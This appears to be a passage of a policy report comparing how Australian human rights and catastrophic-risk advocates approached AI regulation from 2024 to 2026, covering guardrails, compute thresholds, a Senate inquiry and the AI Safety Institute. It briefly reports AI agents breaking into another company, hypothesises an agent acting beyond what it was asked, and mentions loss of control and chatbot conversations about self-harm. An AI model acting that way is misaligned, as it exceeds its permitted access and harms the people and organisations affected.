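The proposal was unclear about which general-purpose models it covered. In one passage, officials said the category related only to "advanced, highly-capable" models, but they later proposed applying the guardrails to all general-purpose models, defined as any model that people can use, or adapt for use, for a variety of purposes. That definition could include a small, fairly weak language model that a student adapts to summarise articles. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Submissions Response to the Proposal Paper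 for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* contained no recommendations, but its request for clarity began with this part of the proposal.

Other governments had made different choices about which general-purpose models to regulate. The Canadian bill would have covered all of them. The EU placed some duties on all models and more on those that posed "systemic risk", which it judged by measures such as a model's complexity, its test results and its number of users. Australian officials asked whether to use a scientific panel or a threshold for computing power, such as $10^{25}$ or $10^{26}$ operations.

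A computing threshold is easy to apply, because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments in its training text. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 7 billion adjustable values on 2 trillion word fragments:

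$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

This is less than a hundredth of the lower threshold. If the training text included detailed instructions for making viruses, the model could still be dangerous. Computing power measures how much work went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Tests of specific abilities are more direct, but a model's abilities can change after release if someone gives it new tools or trains it further.

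A capability test also misses harm from simple systems. Robodebt caused enormous damage with basic arithmetic. No capability threshold, however low, would catch a program like that, because the danger came from the department's power over people on low incomes.

### What the three organisations wanted

The Human Technology Institute and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) both concentrated on how AI is used. For the catastrophic-risk side, the best public record is *Mandatory Guardrails*, an unsigned summary of a submission. It is probably by Good Ancestors, because it says there was not enough time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety, and Good Ancestors normally does that coordination. The submission may have included points that the summary omits, so the table separates points missing from the summary from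 points that a submission did not address.

| Question | Human Technology Institute | Human Rights Commission | Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative basis | International human rights law, using the rights already listed in a 2011 federal Act | Human rights in Australian law and treaties | No legal basis in the summary; stresses serious risks, including catastrophe |
| Principles or lists | Principles in a risk matrix, with the field of use as one factor | Principles plus a list that leaves room for other uses | Not in the summary, though an attachment compared the EU and Canadian definitions |
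| General-purpose models | No concluded view | Silent | Meaningful duties for frontier developers; no single set of guardrails for all AI |
| Who checks a firm's own risk rating | A regulator or other independent body, on request and perhaps compulsorily in some fields | Silent | Not in the summary |
| Defence and national security | No broad exemption; an independent body decides each application | Silent | Not in the summary |
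| Banned uses | The minister could prohibit AI that unjustifiably restricts human rights | A category of prohibited uses, including social scoring | Not in the summary |
| Preferred legal option | Framework Act or AI Act | AI Act | Not in the summary |

The two human rights organisations differed less over lists than the table might suggest. Both would list risky fields, but the institute wanted to add administrative decisions by government and would let other evidence outweigh a system's field. The Commission wanted AI that hires, promotes or dismisses people to count as high-risk. It argued that an applicant who cannot find out how a program rejected her may be unable to prove discrimination. If hiring were on the list, she would not have to argue that the program was risky enough to regulate.

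Both organisations thought officials had used human rights too narrowly. The Commission pointed out that none of the guardrails required high-risk AI to comply with human rights, and asked the government to add this to the duty to manage risks. A developer whose product limited people's rights would then have to justify the limit. Farthing and colleagues wanted the definition of risk to be based on human rights law. One advantage is that courts and other bodies have been interpreting those rights for decades, whereas "risk of harm" has no settled meaning. Human rights law also has a test for resolving conflicts, which is whether a restriction serves a legitimate purpose, is likely to achieve it and goes no further than necessary.

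That method works for familiar conflicts, such as the one between privacy and crime prevention, but it is harder to apply to a small chance of many deaths. The institute's matrix would count a system's benefits as well as its dangers. The institute also described the right to life as absolute, which means a government can never justify limiting it. If so, it is unclear how any commercial benefit could count in favour of a model that might kill people, however small the chance. The treaty is less strict, since it forbids only arbitrary killing. A regulator would still need to know how much risk was acceptable.

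The design of the matrix could also hide catastrophic risk. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from one to five and multiply the two, though the institute did not propose this method. In a hypothetical example, a recruitment tool that will probably reject some qualified people scores four for likelihood and three for severity, or 12 out of 25. A biological model that is very unlikely to help cause a pandemic scores one for likelihood and five for severity, or five out of 25. The recruitment tool looks more than twice as risky only because the severity scale stops at five, so a pandemic counts as less than twice as severe as losing job opportunities. Parliament could avoid this problem by classifying any system that poses a credible risk of mass death as high-risk.

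The institute said it would keep discussing general-purpose models with the government and with experts such as the Gradient Institute. According to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient sat on the AI Expert Group with Edward Santow, the institute's co-director. Gradient had warned the government about frontier models in 2023, so the institute was willing to take advice from people who worried about advanced AI.

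The institute also discussed an emergency "kill switch" for AI that behaves dangerously. On controlling advanced AI, it cited a Campaign for AI Safety fact sheet by Nik Samoylov. This is a small, one-way example of a human rights organisation using a catastrophic-risk group's work. Farthing and colleagues asked the government to consider the switch further but were not fully persuaded. They thought that a company that needs one has already let its system become very dangerous, and that testing and outside oversight from the start would probably work better.

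Good Ancestors supported the government's general direction and thought a duty to find and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at leading AI laboratories. But it argued that one set of guardrails for every model, developer and deployer would regulate some too heavily, others too lightly, or both. For example, requiring a small business to commission a formal assessment of an adapted language model could cost more than the risk justifies. A frontier developer could set up a good complaints process for people its model affects without learning whether the model can hack a power station.

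The department had partly anticipated this objection from Good Ancestors. It said the guardrails would need to fit the risks of each system, and asked whether general-purpose models should have different ones.

### Who checks, and who escapes

Under the proposal, companies would first rate the risk of their own systems. The institute wanted to let them ask a regulator or certifier to confirm or change the rating. This would help companies that were unsure, but one that had carelessly rated its system low-risk would have little reason to ask. The institute suggested that review might be compulsory in some fields, such as weapons. It also wanted a regulator that could investigate breaches without waiting for a complaint.

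The institute did not want companies to certify their own compliance either. It suggested that outside auditors could check most high-risk systems and a regulator could check the most dangerous. It warned that under a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring algorithms, some companies had avoided the requirements or failed to publish poor results.

The institute disagreed more clearly with the government over defence. The government proposed to treat military and national security uses separately, as the United States and the EU do. The institute replied that these uses include surveillance and autonomous weapons, where mistakes can be especially serious. It wanted agencies to apply for specific exemptions, much as police apply for warrants. Work safety law already has similarly narrow exemptions. For example, the military can avoid the duty to report a death immediately during overseas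 operations, but the rest of the Act still applies. The institute's proposal should appeal to people worried about catastrophe, because a blanket exemption would free some of the most dangerous uses of AI from even basic testing.

The two human rights organisations also wanted different kinds of bans. The Commission named uses that Parliament should prohibit, including sexual deepfakes and social scoring, in which a government or company rates people on their general behaviour. It also called facial recognition an unacceptable risk, though it wanted only the moratorium it had proposed in 2021. The institute wanted the minister to have the power to prohibit systems or declare them high-risk. It was concerned about organisations making significant decisions using facial recognition that claims to detect emotions or sexual orientation. A minister with this power can act faster than Parliament,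 but one who dislikes regulation can choose not to use it.

The consumer group CHOICE was close to the Commission, since it also wanted prohibited uses and a standalone law.

### Four systems put to the tests

The four systems below are illustrations, and the ratings are inferences from the documents. None of the three organisations assessed these cases together.

| System | Human Technology Institute | Human Rights Commission | Good Ancestors |
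|---|---|---|---|
| Automated debt system | High-risk, if it is AI | High-risk, if it is AI | No test for this in the summary |
| Recruitment tool | High-risk | High-risk | No test for this in the summary |
| Frontier agent with internet access | Depends on the matrix | Unclear | Duties for the developer |
| Downloadable model with dangerous biological knowledge | Probably high-risk | Arguably high-risk | Duties if it counts as frontier AI |

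If a welfare agency used software to compare tax and benefit records and send out debt notices, as in Robodebt, the notices should easily meet the rights tests, but the software might not count as AI. Officials proposed to define AI as a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and the EU definition that the institute suggested uses the same word. That would include software that learns from past cases which people to pursue, but probably not software that divides a yearly income by 26, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote. The government was working separately on a legal framework for automated decisions, which would have to cover this gap.

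EU law can also exempt AI that performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. An agency might claim this exemption for its software, especially if an official glanced at each notice. A similar Australian exemption would need to depend on what the official actually did.

The recruitment tool is the easiest of the four to classify. Officials used almost the same example, the Commission would have put it on its list, and the institute accepted employment as a risky field. Deciding who has to test it is harder. If a recruiter built the tool with a general-purpose model from an American company, the institute would let the recruiter rely on the developer's tests as long as the recruiter used the model as intended. But if the developer had approved the model only for drafting emails, the recruiter would have to check whether it ranked applicants fairly.

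Suppose a company releases a frontier agent that can browse the web, write code and send messages, and sells it as an office assistant. It would look fairly harmless if judged by that purpose. The government's second route would still cover it because it is a general-purpose model, and Good Ancestors plainly wanted duties for this sort of system. The institute's matrix includes harm to society and the economy, but the result would depend on the regulator's estimate of how likely the agent was to do something nobody asked for. In 2024 that estimate would have been mostly guesswork. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company in 2026, a developer could hardly claim that such harm was unforeseeable. A use test therefore improves as incidents accumulate, but it might not identify a catastrophic risk before the first incident.

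The biological model shows a weakness in the government's plan. It counts as general-purpose AI if it is a chatbot that knows a lot about viruses, but it may not if a laboratory built it only to design proteins. It would then be high-risk only under the use test, which depends on the developer foreseeing misuse. Good Ancestors' emphasis on frontier developers might miss it too, since a specialised model can be dangerous without being among the most capable overall. The institute's test covers safety and severe harm to society, so it should apply to this model if the matrix gives enough weight to unlikely disasters. The Commission's test could cover it through the right to life, although the Commission's submission did not discuss any danger of this kind.

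Even if a model were labelled correctly, several guardrails would fail once people had downloaded it. The developer could not monitor its use or make sure that a person could intervene. The institute's proposed plan for decommissioning a system would not help, because deleting the original would not delete the copies. Only the duties that apply before release would be useful, especially testing, and testing would help only if a bad result could stop the release. Australia would also struggle to enforce these duties against a developer overseas.

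### A statute with both tests

One law could use both tests, treating AI as high-risk if either its use met the rights-based test or the model met a capability test. The duties could differ depending on which test was met. A deployer who uses AI to make decisions about people would have to tell them about it, provide human oversight and let them challenge the result. The developer of a dangerous model would have to test it before release, report the results and protect the model from theft. If a recruiter used a frontier model, the recruiter would have the first set of duties and the developer the second.

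This would address Good Ancestors' objection to a single set of guardrails while keeping everything the human rights organisations requested. Neither organisation argued against duties based on capability, and the summary contains no argument against duties based on use. By that measure, the groups did not clash in this consultation, and their stated disagreements were mainly with the government.

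People who accepted both tests would still disagree on some choices. The institute thinks laws that apply to any technology should be the main response to AI, with AI-specific laws secondary. Good Ancestors' case for frontier duties depends much more on AI-specific law. Somebody would also have to set the capability threshold, because human rights law can justify having one but doesn't specify the level.

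The foreign legislative models were less secure than they looked in 2024. If Australia chose an AI Act, the institute preferred something like Canada's bill to the EU law because the bill was simpler. That bill failed, as Future of Good's *A race to regulate* recounts. The EU kept its combination of listed uses and duties for general-purpose AI models, but the legal website Just Security notes that the European Commission has begun to soften and delay parts of it under pressure over the cost to business. Australia never tested its own version because the government dropped the guardrails in December 2025.

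## A dedicated AI law: shared demand, from the Senate inquiry to the National AI Plan

By December 2025, when the government dropped the guardrails, both groups were asking for a dedicated AI law. They had adopted that position separately and rather late. At the 2024 Senate inquiry, the Human Rights Commission wanted Parliament to strengthen existing laws first, while Good Ancestors put most of its effort into arguing for an AI safety institute.

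In January 2024, before the inquiry began, the government said that existing laws did not adequately prevent AI harms, according to *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the final report of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. The government also promised to consider compulsory duties for high-risk AI, and it acknowledged "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" as well as near-term risks to vulnerable people. The main question for witnesses was therefore how to fill the gaps in the law.

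### What the organisations asked the Senate for

Labor senator Tony Sheldon chaired the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, with Greens senator David Shoebridge as deputy chair (*Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The committee received 245 submissions and held six public hearings in Sydney and Canberra between May and September 2024, according to Piracy Monitor's *Australian AI recommendations set up tension between business interests and human rights*.

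The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Adopting AI in Australia* (2024) makes six recommendations. The Commission wanted Parliament to strengthen existing laws and then add AI-specific legislation, "if necessary", for risks those laws did not cover. It also wanted a human rights-centred approach to AI and an independent AI Commissioner. The other recommendations dealt with disinformation, foreign interference and AI's effect on the climate.

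One of the Commission's examples was a program that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The program was trained on past health spending. Black patients had had less money to spend, so the program recommended them for the same care as white patients only when their symptoms were much worse. The Commission also thought deepfakes should count as high-risk, especially in pornography and elections.

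Lorraine Finlay, who followed Edward Santow as Human Rights Commissioner, gave evidence on 20 May. She told senators that discrimination law already covers new technology, so Parliament should adapt existing laws where it can and then look for gaps that need specific rules. The committee quoted her straight after the Digital Industry Group, an industry body that wanted the government to consider clarifying existing laws before passing new ones about AI. Unlike the group, she probably reasoned that people who can already sue for discrimination shouldn't have to wait for an AI law.

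The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy group, went further and recommended a law like the EU's AI Act, mainly because EU law requires developers and deployers to document their systems and identify AI-generated content. Digital Rights Watch, which had asked for a standalone AI law in 2023, gave the inquiry general comments because its terms of reference were so broad.

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence lists a submission from Santow for the Human Technology Institute in *Submissions and additional information*, but does not quote it in the chapter on regulation. In its guardrails submission that October, the institute accepted either a framework Act or an AI Act.

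On the catastrophic-risk side, Good Ancestors Policy told the committee about misuse and loss of control. Most of its submission covered how Australia could set up an AI safety institute to evaluate advanced systems, promote research and work with similar bodies overseas. The charity's own summary does not mention a dedicated AI law. Greg Sadler argued in evidence on 16 August that the existing National AI Centre could not do the institute's job because its task of promoting AI competes with safety.

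Soroush Pour, chief executive of the start-up Harmony Intelligence, appeared at the same hearing. His company tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* quotes him warning that the results "could be catastrophic" if the government did not deal with these risks. He also said an institute would help create a powerful new export industry. The same press release cites a forecast that companies that check the safety of AI could together earn US$276 billion a year by the end of the decade. Harmony Intelligence is one of those companies, so senators had reason to judge the forecast separately from the warning.

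Microsoft also supported an institute. Lee Hickin, its technology policy lead for Asia, told senators that Australia had an opportunity to join the countries that already had one. The support was useful, but an institute that studies models would require much less of Microsoft than a law that regulates them.

Finlay spoke almost three months before Sadler and Pour, so neither side had to respond to the other in person. The committee's chapter on regulation quotes no witness from either group criticising the other or endorsing its concerns. The Commission came closest to an endorsement when it quoted a United Nations resolution that mentions accidents and threats from malicious actors, but it did not develop the point.

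Their evidence overlapped on elections. Harmony Intelligence listed election manipulation among its large-scale risks, and about half of the Commission's submission was about deepfakes and disinformation. The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, listed human rights risks and "existential risks" together, but it used the second phrase for questions about what it means to be human, not for extinction.

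### What the committee recommended

The final report recommended a whole-of-economy law for high-risk AI, the most ambitious of the government's three options. The committee rejected only amending existing laws one field at a time because it expected this to leave gaps and inconsistencies.

Suppose Parliament requires tests for hiring software in one year and for credit-scoring software two years later, and a company sells the same model for both purposes. For those two years, an employer would have to test the model before using it to reject an applicant, but a bank could use it untested to refuse a loan. Parliament would also have to keep updating each statute as the technology changed.

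The committee accepted that a new Act could duplicate existing rules, and it still wanted targeted amendments in fields such as workplace safety. It also thought a single Act would better match what other jurisdictions were doing or planning, including Canada, whose bill later failed.

The Senate committee wanted high-risk AI to be defined by general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples. This is almost what the Human Rights Commission had requested in the guardrails consultation, but the position can't be credited to the Commission alone, because the Law Council and the Tech Council, an industry body, also supported the approach.

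The third recommendation was to put general-purpose models on that list. Catastrophic-risk advocates had been asking for duties on the developers of such models, so this looks like their biggest success in the report. The committee's reasons were mostly about something else. Senators had spent months asking large technology companies what data they used, and had received poor answers:

- Amazon confirmed that it used a limited number of voice recordings from its Alexa devices, but did not answer most of the follow-up questions.
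- Meta said it had trained its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. It did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp.
- Google received a list of 28 of its products and a question about which ones supplied training data. It replied that it used publicly available data and referred senators to its privacy policy.

The committee justified the recommendation by citing this secrecy, the companies' market power, their use of copyrighted work and personal information, and the many possible uses of their models. It did not mention weapons or loss of control in that passage. A law based on these reasons could require a developer to disclose its training data without requiring it to check whether the model helps someone make a virus. The recommendation also set no threshold, despite Good Ancestors' warning against treating all models alike.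 The committee said only that firms able to build these models could afford to comply.

The report did discuss catastrophic risk. Four of its 38 paragraphs on risk are about frontier AI. The committee described frontier AI using a paper from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, and relied on Good Ancestors for an account of what Australia had promised in the Bletchley Declaration. In its conclusions, the committee said that preventing the "problematic and catastrophic" use of AI was a key consideration for regulation.

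However, the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence did not mention catastrophe in any of the 13 recommendations in its final report. Nor did it recommend a safety institute, an AI Commissioner or the screening of synthetic DNA. Human rights advocates had more success on automated decisions. The committee recommended that people have a right to meaningful information about how computers make significant decisions about them, and that the government carry out the Robodebt Royal Commission's proposals for a legal framework and a monitoring body.

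### The dissent and the additional comments

In *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds wrote that the committee's Coalition members did not "necessarily oppose" an AI Act but wanted one only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws could not. The members expected any such Act to reduce productivity.

This sequence of steps is very close to what the Human Rights Commission had recommended in May. The two differed in how readily they would conclude that a gap existed. The Coalition senators thought that some submissions exaggerated the dangers to workers, and they rejected one submitter's claim that keystroke and email monitoring were incompatible with fundamental rights.

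They also thought that sound principles would make a list of high-risk uses unnecessary. Without the list, it would have been unclear whether the law covered general-purpose models, because the committee planned to cover them through the list. But the dissenting senators called the government's inaction "a disgrace", given that it had admitted in January that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm.

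The Australian Greens objected that the committee's focus on high-risk AI neglected the risks of ordinary uses. They asked for a national strategy, protection for performers and writers against companies reinterpreting old contracts to cover AI, and a plan for the environmental effects of data centres. They did not mention catastrophic risk in their comments.

Their most unusual proposal was that the government should let a computer make a decision without human intervention only if the people affected would be better off. Robodebt would have failed this test. One way to apply it would be to let software approve claims but send every refusal to an official. The rule is harder to apply when a decision is partly favourable. If a person asks for $500 a week in support and the computer grants $300, she is better off than if she had received nothing, but she may still be getting $200 less than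 the law entitles her to.

*Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) combined the main demands of both groups. Pocock, an independent senator, supported all the majority's recommendations but wanted some to "go further, faster". He asked for a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and a national AI safety centre in the next federal budget, and he quoted Sadler's evidence in support of the centre. At the August hearing, after hearing what Canada and the United Kingdom spent on their institutes, he had said that a similar sum seemed "very doable".

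Good Ancestors therefore persuaded Senator Pocock, but not the committee, to support an institute on the record. His comments also show that it was possible to support both an institute and a law.

### The letter of March 2025

On 24 March 2025, before a federal election, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking the next government for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. The catastrophic-risk campaign was now asking for the same kind of law as the Human Rights Commission, which had endorsed an AI Act the previous October.

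In a press release reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy, the organisers compared AI with aviation, where people fly because they trust the safety system, and argued that Australians would be slow to adopt AI without a similar system. They said that Australia had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create or expand a safety institute, and was the only signatory that had not done so. In calling for an AI law, they cited the government's own guardrails paper and asked the next Parliament to act on it. They also launched a scorecard so that voters could compare candidates' positions.

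The release names few supporters. Besides Toby Ord, it quotes Paul Salmon, a professor who studies how people and technology interact, and Yanni Kyriacos, director of AI Safety Australia & New Zealand. Salmon wanted an Act to help make AI "safe, ethical, and beneficial to humanity", words a human rights advocate could easily have used.

The copies sent in May to the new ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, had signatures from experts, public figures and concerned citizens, according to EIN Presswire. A Good Ancestors white paper suggested further steps, such as hosting the next international AI summit and revising the voluntary safety standard. It left bioweapons, mass unemployment and interference in democracy for a discussion of longer-term issues.

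Neither press release names a human rights organisation, or anyone working for one, as a signatory. Members of the public could sign, so the hundreds of signatories may well include a human rights advocate. But the campaign wanted to show broad support, so it had good reason to publicise a signature from the Human Rights Commission or Digital Rights Watch if it had one.

The closest sign of a connection comes from Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group founded in 1994. On 26 March, two days after the letter, it published its own call for "Urgent Legislative Action on AI Safety". It may have been responding to the letter or taking advantage of the same election campaign.

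### The Commission's case for an AI Act

*Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business* (Finlay, 2025) argued for an Australian AI Act in August 2025, shortly before a government productivity roundtable. Finlay wanted the Act to impose guardrails on high-risk AI, prohibit unacceptable uses and require human oversight.

Finlay wrote that the Commission had "consistently" called for a law setting enforceable standards for AI. This fairly describes its general direction, but its emphasis had changed. In May 2024 the Commission wanted AI-specific legislation only if existing laws proved inadequate. Now Finlay warned that the search for gaps "must not become an excuse for inaction". The positions are compatible because the government had since identified several gaps in its guardrails paper, including that many existing laws assume a human makes each decision.

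Finlay, like Sadler, presented regulation as a way to get more AI rather than less. Sadler had told the Senate inquiry that the government could not achieve its economic goals for AI without satisfying Australians that it was working to make AI safe. Finlay wrote that trust gives companies a competitive advantage and that clear rules help them invest. She cited Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool, which had disadvantaged women, while he was worried about the next generation of frontier models.

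This argument depends on a claim about business. If a minister believes that companies will adopt AI quickly without a new law, or that a cheaper measure will reassure the public, the economic case for an Act becomes much weaker. The original cases, that people are suffering discrimination or might die in a pandemic, do not depend on that claim.

### Reactions to the National AI Plan

Human rights advocates did not respond with one voice to the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025.

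The UTS Human Technology Institute responded mildly to the plan. Nicholas Davis said it "correctly puts workers and communities at its centre" and asked the government to speed up privacy reform. Santow said Australia's failure to modernise its laws was already causing harm through scams, deepfakes and abuse, and asked how the government would support regulators. Neither mentioned the guardrails or a dedicated law.

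The institute's preference for technology-neutral laws helps explain its silence, since the plan was closer to its views than to those of other human rights advocates. It may also have seen little use in criticising a decision the government had already made. Still, it had been willing to support an AI Act only a year earlier, and its silence made the decision easier to defend.

Digital Rights Watch was much angrier, accusing the government in its *Media Release* (2025) of giving in to big technology companies. The group welcomed the plan's promises on privacy, regulators and workers, but called them aspirations rather than commitments. Tom Sulston, its head of policy, said the government had refused to make basic demands of the industry for risk management plans, testing and transparency.

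It listed only present harms, including biased health care systems and chatbots that promote suicide. Yet its main complaint was that the government did not want to regulate AI "before" it hurt people, and regulating before harm occurs is also the central idea of the catastrophic-risk campaign.

Electronic Frontiers Australia made the same complaint just before the plan came out. Its chair, John Pane, compared the government's approach with the "light touch" privacy principles of 2000, which he considered a complete failure. The group argued that existing laws mostly respond after harm occurs, and that AI harms can go undetected, can spread instantly and may be irreversible. It wanted compulsory risk assessments in fields such as health care, policing and finance, and a ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

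Good Ancestors had warned of irreversible harm from models that anyone can download. Electronic Frontiers Australia applied the same idea to surveillance and discrimination. Both arguments lead to the legal conclusion that a right to sue afterwards is not enough.

The group was also unimpressed by the new AI Safety Institute, which Pane said was starting to look like a "lame duck", particularly if it could not prevent uses of AI that other countries had banned or restricted to protect human rights. Australians for AI Safety, by contrast, had announced a week before the plan that experts were "cautiously optimistic" about the institute. The two groups differed in attitude but did not quite disagree about whether an institute is worth having, because Pane objected to its lack of power, and the catastrophic-risk campaign wanted binding law as well.

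The plan rejected the AI Act that Finlay, of the Human Rights Commission, had recommended less than four months earlier. The government had granted one of the two requests in the letter from Good Ancestors and its allies.

### The scrapped expert body and Toby Walsh's address

The government also gave up on a forum where people from both sides might have met regularly. In February 2024 Ed Husic had appointed the temporary AI Expert Group to advise on how to define "high risk" and on possible guardrails. According to FST, its members included Santow, Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute, Toby Walsh, and Nicolas Suzor, a researcher at a national centre on automated decision-making.

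The government chose all of the group's members, and none represented a campaign. But in the group, a former human rights commissioner and people who worried about advanced AI had worked on the same legal duties. The 2024 budget included money for a permanent successor to the group.

Burgess (2026) reported in *Australia at risk of 'supercharged' harm from unregulated AI, Toby Walsh warns* that the government spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 on plans for this permanent body before scrapping it. A spokesperson for the industry minister said the new institute could itself test and monitor AI and advise on gaps in the law "if and as they emerge", so the government would not depend solely on outside experts.

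That is a reasonable argument for having technical staff, but they do not replace independent advice. Outside experts can say publicly that the minister's policy is wrong, which officials will normally say only in private.

Walsh made the same point at the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February 2026, the day after news of the expert body came out. He said that he and his colleagues would keep offering advice, but now in public, and that he was sure the government would find this "much more uncomfortable". He criticised the influence of technology companies and said they had given more to political parties at the last election than mining companies had.

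Most of the address, as Burgess reported it, was about people AI had already harmed. Walsh told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm. His parents are suing OpenAI. Walsh also cited company data showing that 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had indicated plans to harm themselves. The figure shows that OpenAI could foresee such conversations, which matters for what a law should require, though it does not show that ChatGPT caused any of those plans.

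Other examples were scam advertisements, software that makes fake nude images, and dangerous medical advice. Walsh concluded that "fresh harms" would need "fresh laws". He thus argued for new AI legislation almost entirely on grounds that human rights advocates share, although he also takes the risk of an AI-related disaster seriously. He also demanded more public investment. Over five years, he said, Canada had invested six times as much in AI as Australia, and Singapore 15 times as much.

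### The government's answer in April 2026

The Australian Government responded to the Senate committee five weeks after Walsh's speech. It answered the three recommendations for a dedicated law together with Pocock's requests for a guardrails bill and a national safety centre. It said that established laws would remain "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that the AI Safety Institute, which "will not be a regulator", would help ministers and regulators keep those laws up to date.

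The government did not explain why existing laws were now enough to build on, when it had told the public in January 2024 that they did not adequately prevent harm. It also did not discuss whether general-purpose models were high-risk, a question that had no practical importance without a law defining high-risk AI.

The table compares some of the main requests with what the committee and the government did about them.

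| Request | Who supported it at the inquiry | Senate committee, November 2024 | Government, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI law | Human Rights Law Centre; Human Rights Commission if gaps remained | Recommended | Relies on existing laws |
| AI safety institute | Good Ancestors, Harmony Intelligence, Microsoft | Not recommended, except by Pocock | Funded, without regulatory powers |
| Independent AI Commissioner | Human Rights Commission | Not recommended | No commitment |
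| Legal framework for automated government decisions | Greens, among others | Recommended | In development |
| Safety screening of synthetic DNA | Good Ancestors | Not recommended | No commitment, but agencies have a joint group on synthetic biology and AI |

Both groups gained something. The planned framework for automated decisions would apply to any technology, as human rights advocates had long wanted. For catastrophic-risk advocates, the joint group on synthetic biology suggests that officials had at least noticed the danger Good Ancestors described. Jay had asked for a safety institute in his submission and was "very glad" to get one, though he complained about the rest of the response.

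### Parallel demands and a divided answer

Human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates campaigned separately for a dedicated AI law. They wrote their own submissions, appeared at different hearings and responded to the National AI Plan in separate statements. Pocock connected their demands more clearly than they did.

There is some evidence that this made it easier for the government to grant the institute and drop the law. Ministers pointed to the institute when answering people who wanted legislation, and again when they scrapped the expert body. They also announced it a week before the plan that abandoned the guardrails, which gave catastrophic-risk advocates something to welcome first. If both groups had said publicly that an institute without a law was unacceptable, ministers would have found it harder to present the institute as a sensible alternative to a law.

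But the requests differed in ways mostly unrelated to who made them. An institute costs the government some money and imposes no duties on companies, whereas an economy-wide law would have imposed duties on thousands of businesses, many of which had just warned the government about productivity. Australia's allies already had institutes, and Australia had made an international commitment to create one, but it had made no similar commitment to pass an AI Act. A government looking for the easiest response would probably have separated the two requests even if every organisation had jointly made both.

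The 2025 letter supports this explanation, because Australians for AI Safety asked for both together and still got only one. Human rights advocates were hardly to blame either, since Digital Rights Watch, Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Human Rights Commission all wanted a law by 2025. The two groups already agreed on the main question when the government decided against them.

A committee with a Labor chair had recommended the law, the Greens and Pocock wanted to go further, and the Coalition senators had not ruled it out, so hostility in Parliament was not the obvious obstacle. The decision belonged to ministers, whose concerns were mostly economic, so a joint letter repeating that Australia needed an AI Act might not have changed their minds.

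A shared proposal for what should be in the Act could have been more useful. Finlay and Pane wanted an Australian AI Act to ban certain uses, while Good Ancestors cared most about duties for frontier developers. Ministers could reject an Act as too expensive without explaining which protections they considered unnecessary. A short agreed list, such as tests before release, a ban on the worst uses and a right to challenge automated decisions, would have required ministers to defend leaving out each item. It would also have made it much harder for industry to claim that the cost was unknown.

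## What an AI safety body is for: commissioner or institute

When the government turned down an AI law and agreed to an AI Safety Institute, it still had to decide what the institute was for. The Human Rights Commission had been asking for a national AI safety body since 2021, but it wanted that body to do a different job from the one catastrophic-risk advocates had in mind.

### The commissioner proposed in 2021

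In its 2021 report, the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner to promote safety and protect human rights. An Act of Parliament would create the office, so a minister who disliked its advice could not close it or change its duties without Parliament. In the media release for the report, the Australian Human Rights Commission (2021) named policing, social security and banking as areas where AI was especially risky.

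The commissioner would mainly help existing regulators. For example, a regulator that once checked a loan officer's reasoning may now have to check a statistical model. The commissioner would teach the regulator's staff how such models work and where they tend to fail, but the regulator would still enforce the law. The commissioner would also monitor trends, advise policymakers and publish guidance for companies and agencies. One suggested task was an audit of all AI-informed decision-making that federal agencies used or planned to use.

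The Commission did not want this office to regulate AI, consistent with its preference for regulating particular uses rather than the technology itself. Some of the organisations it consulted wanted a tougher body. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties suggested the office should be able to audit algorithms for bias and then impose a ban or a fine. The Digital Industry Group, whose members include Google and Facebook, worried that close monitoring of algorithms could expose commercial secrets. The Commission chose a middle course, in which the commissioner could investigate or audit AI in some circumstances but would do so sparingly.

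It also rejected the idea that the commissioner should promote innovation. It argued that companies already had commercial reasons to do that, while far fewer bodies looked after safety and human rights. Greg Sadler objected to using the National AI Centre as a safety institute for similar reasons.

In a footnote, the 2021 report cites Effective Altruism ANZ, a group from the movement to which Good Ancestors has links, to support the view that a new body should protect people at particular risk from AI, such as people with disability. The citation shows that someone from that movement took part in the Commission's consultation years before the 2023 campaign, though a single footnote does not amount to cooperation.

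By May 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission was calling the proposed office an AI Commissioner, without the word "safety". It asked for the office again in its *Australian Human Rights Assessment 2026 Fact Sheets* (2026), adding that the government might implement the proposal "to some extent" through the AI Safety Institute. Other human rights advocates had begun asking for more. In June 2026 Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) asked a Senate inquiry into data centres for an independent regulator called the Australian AI Safety Commission.

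### An institute to test frontier models

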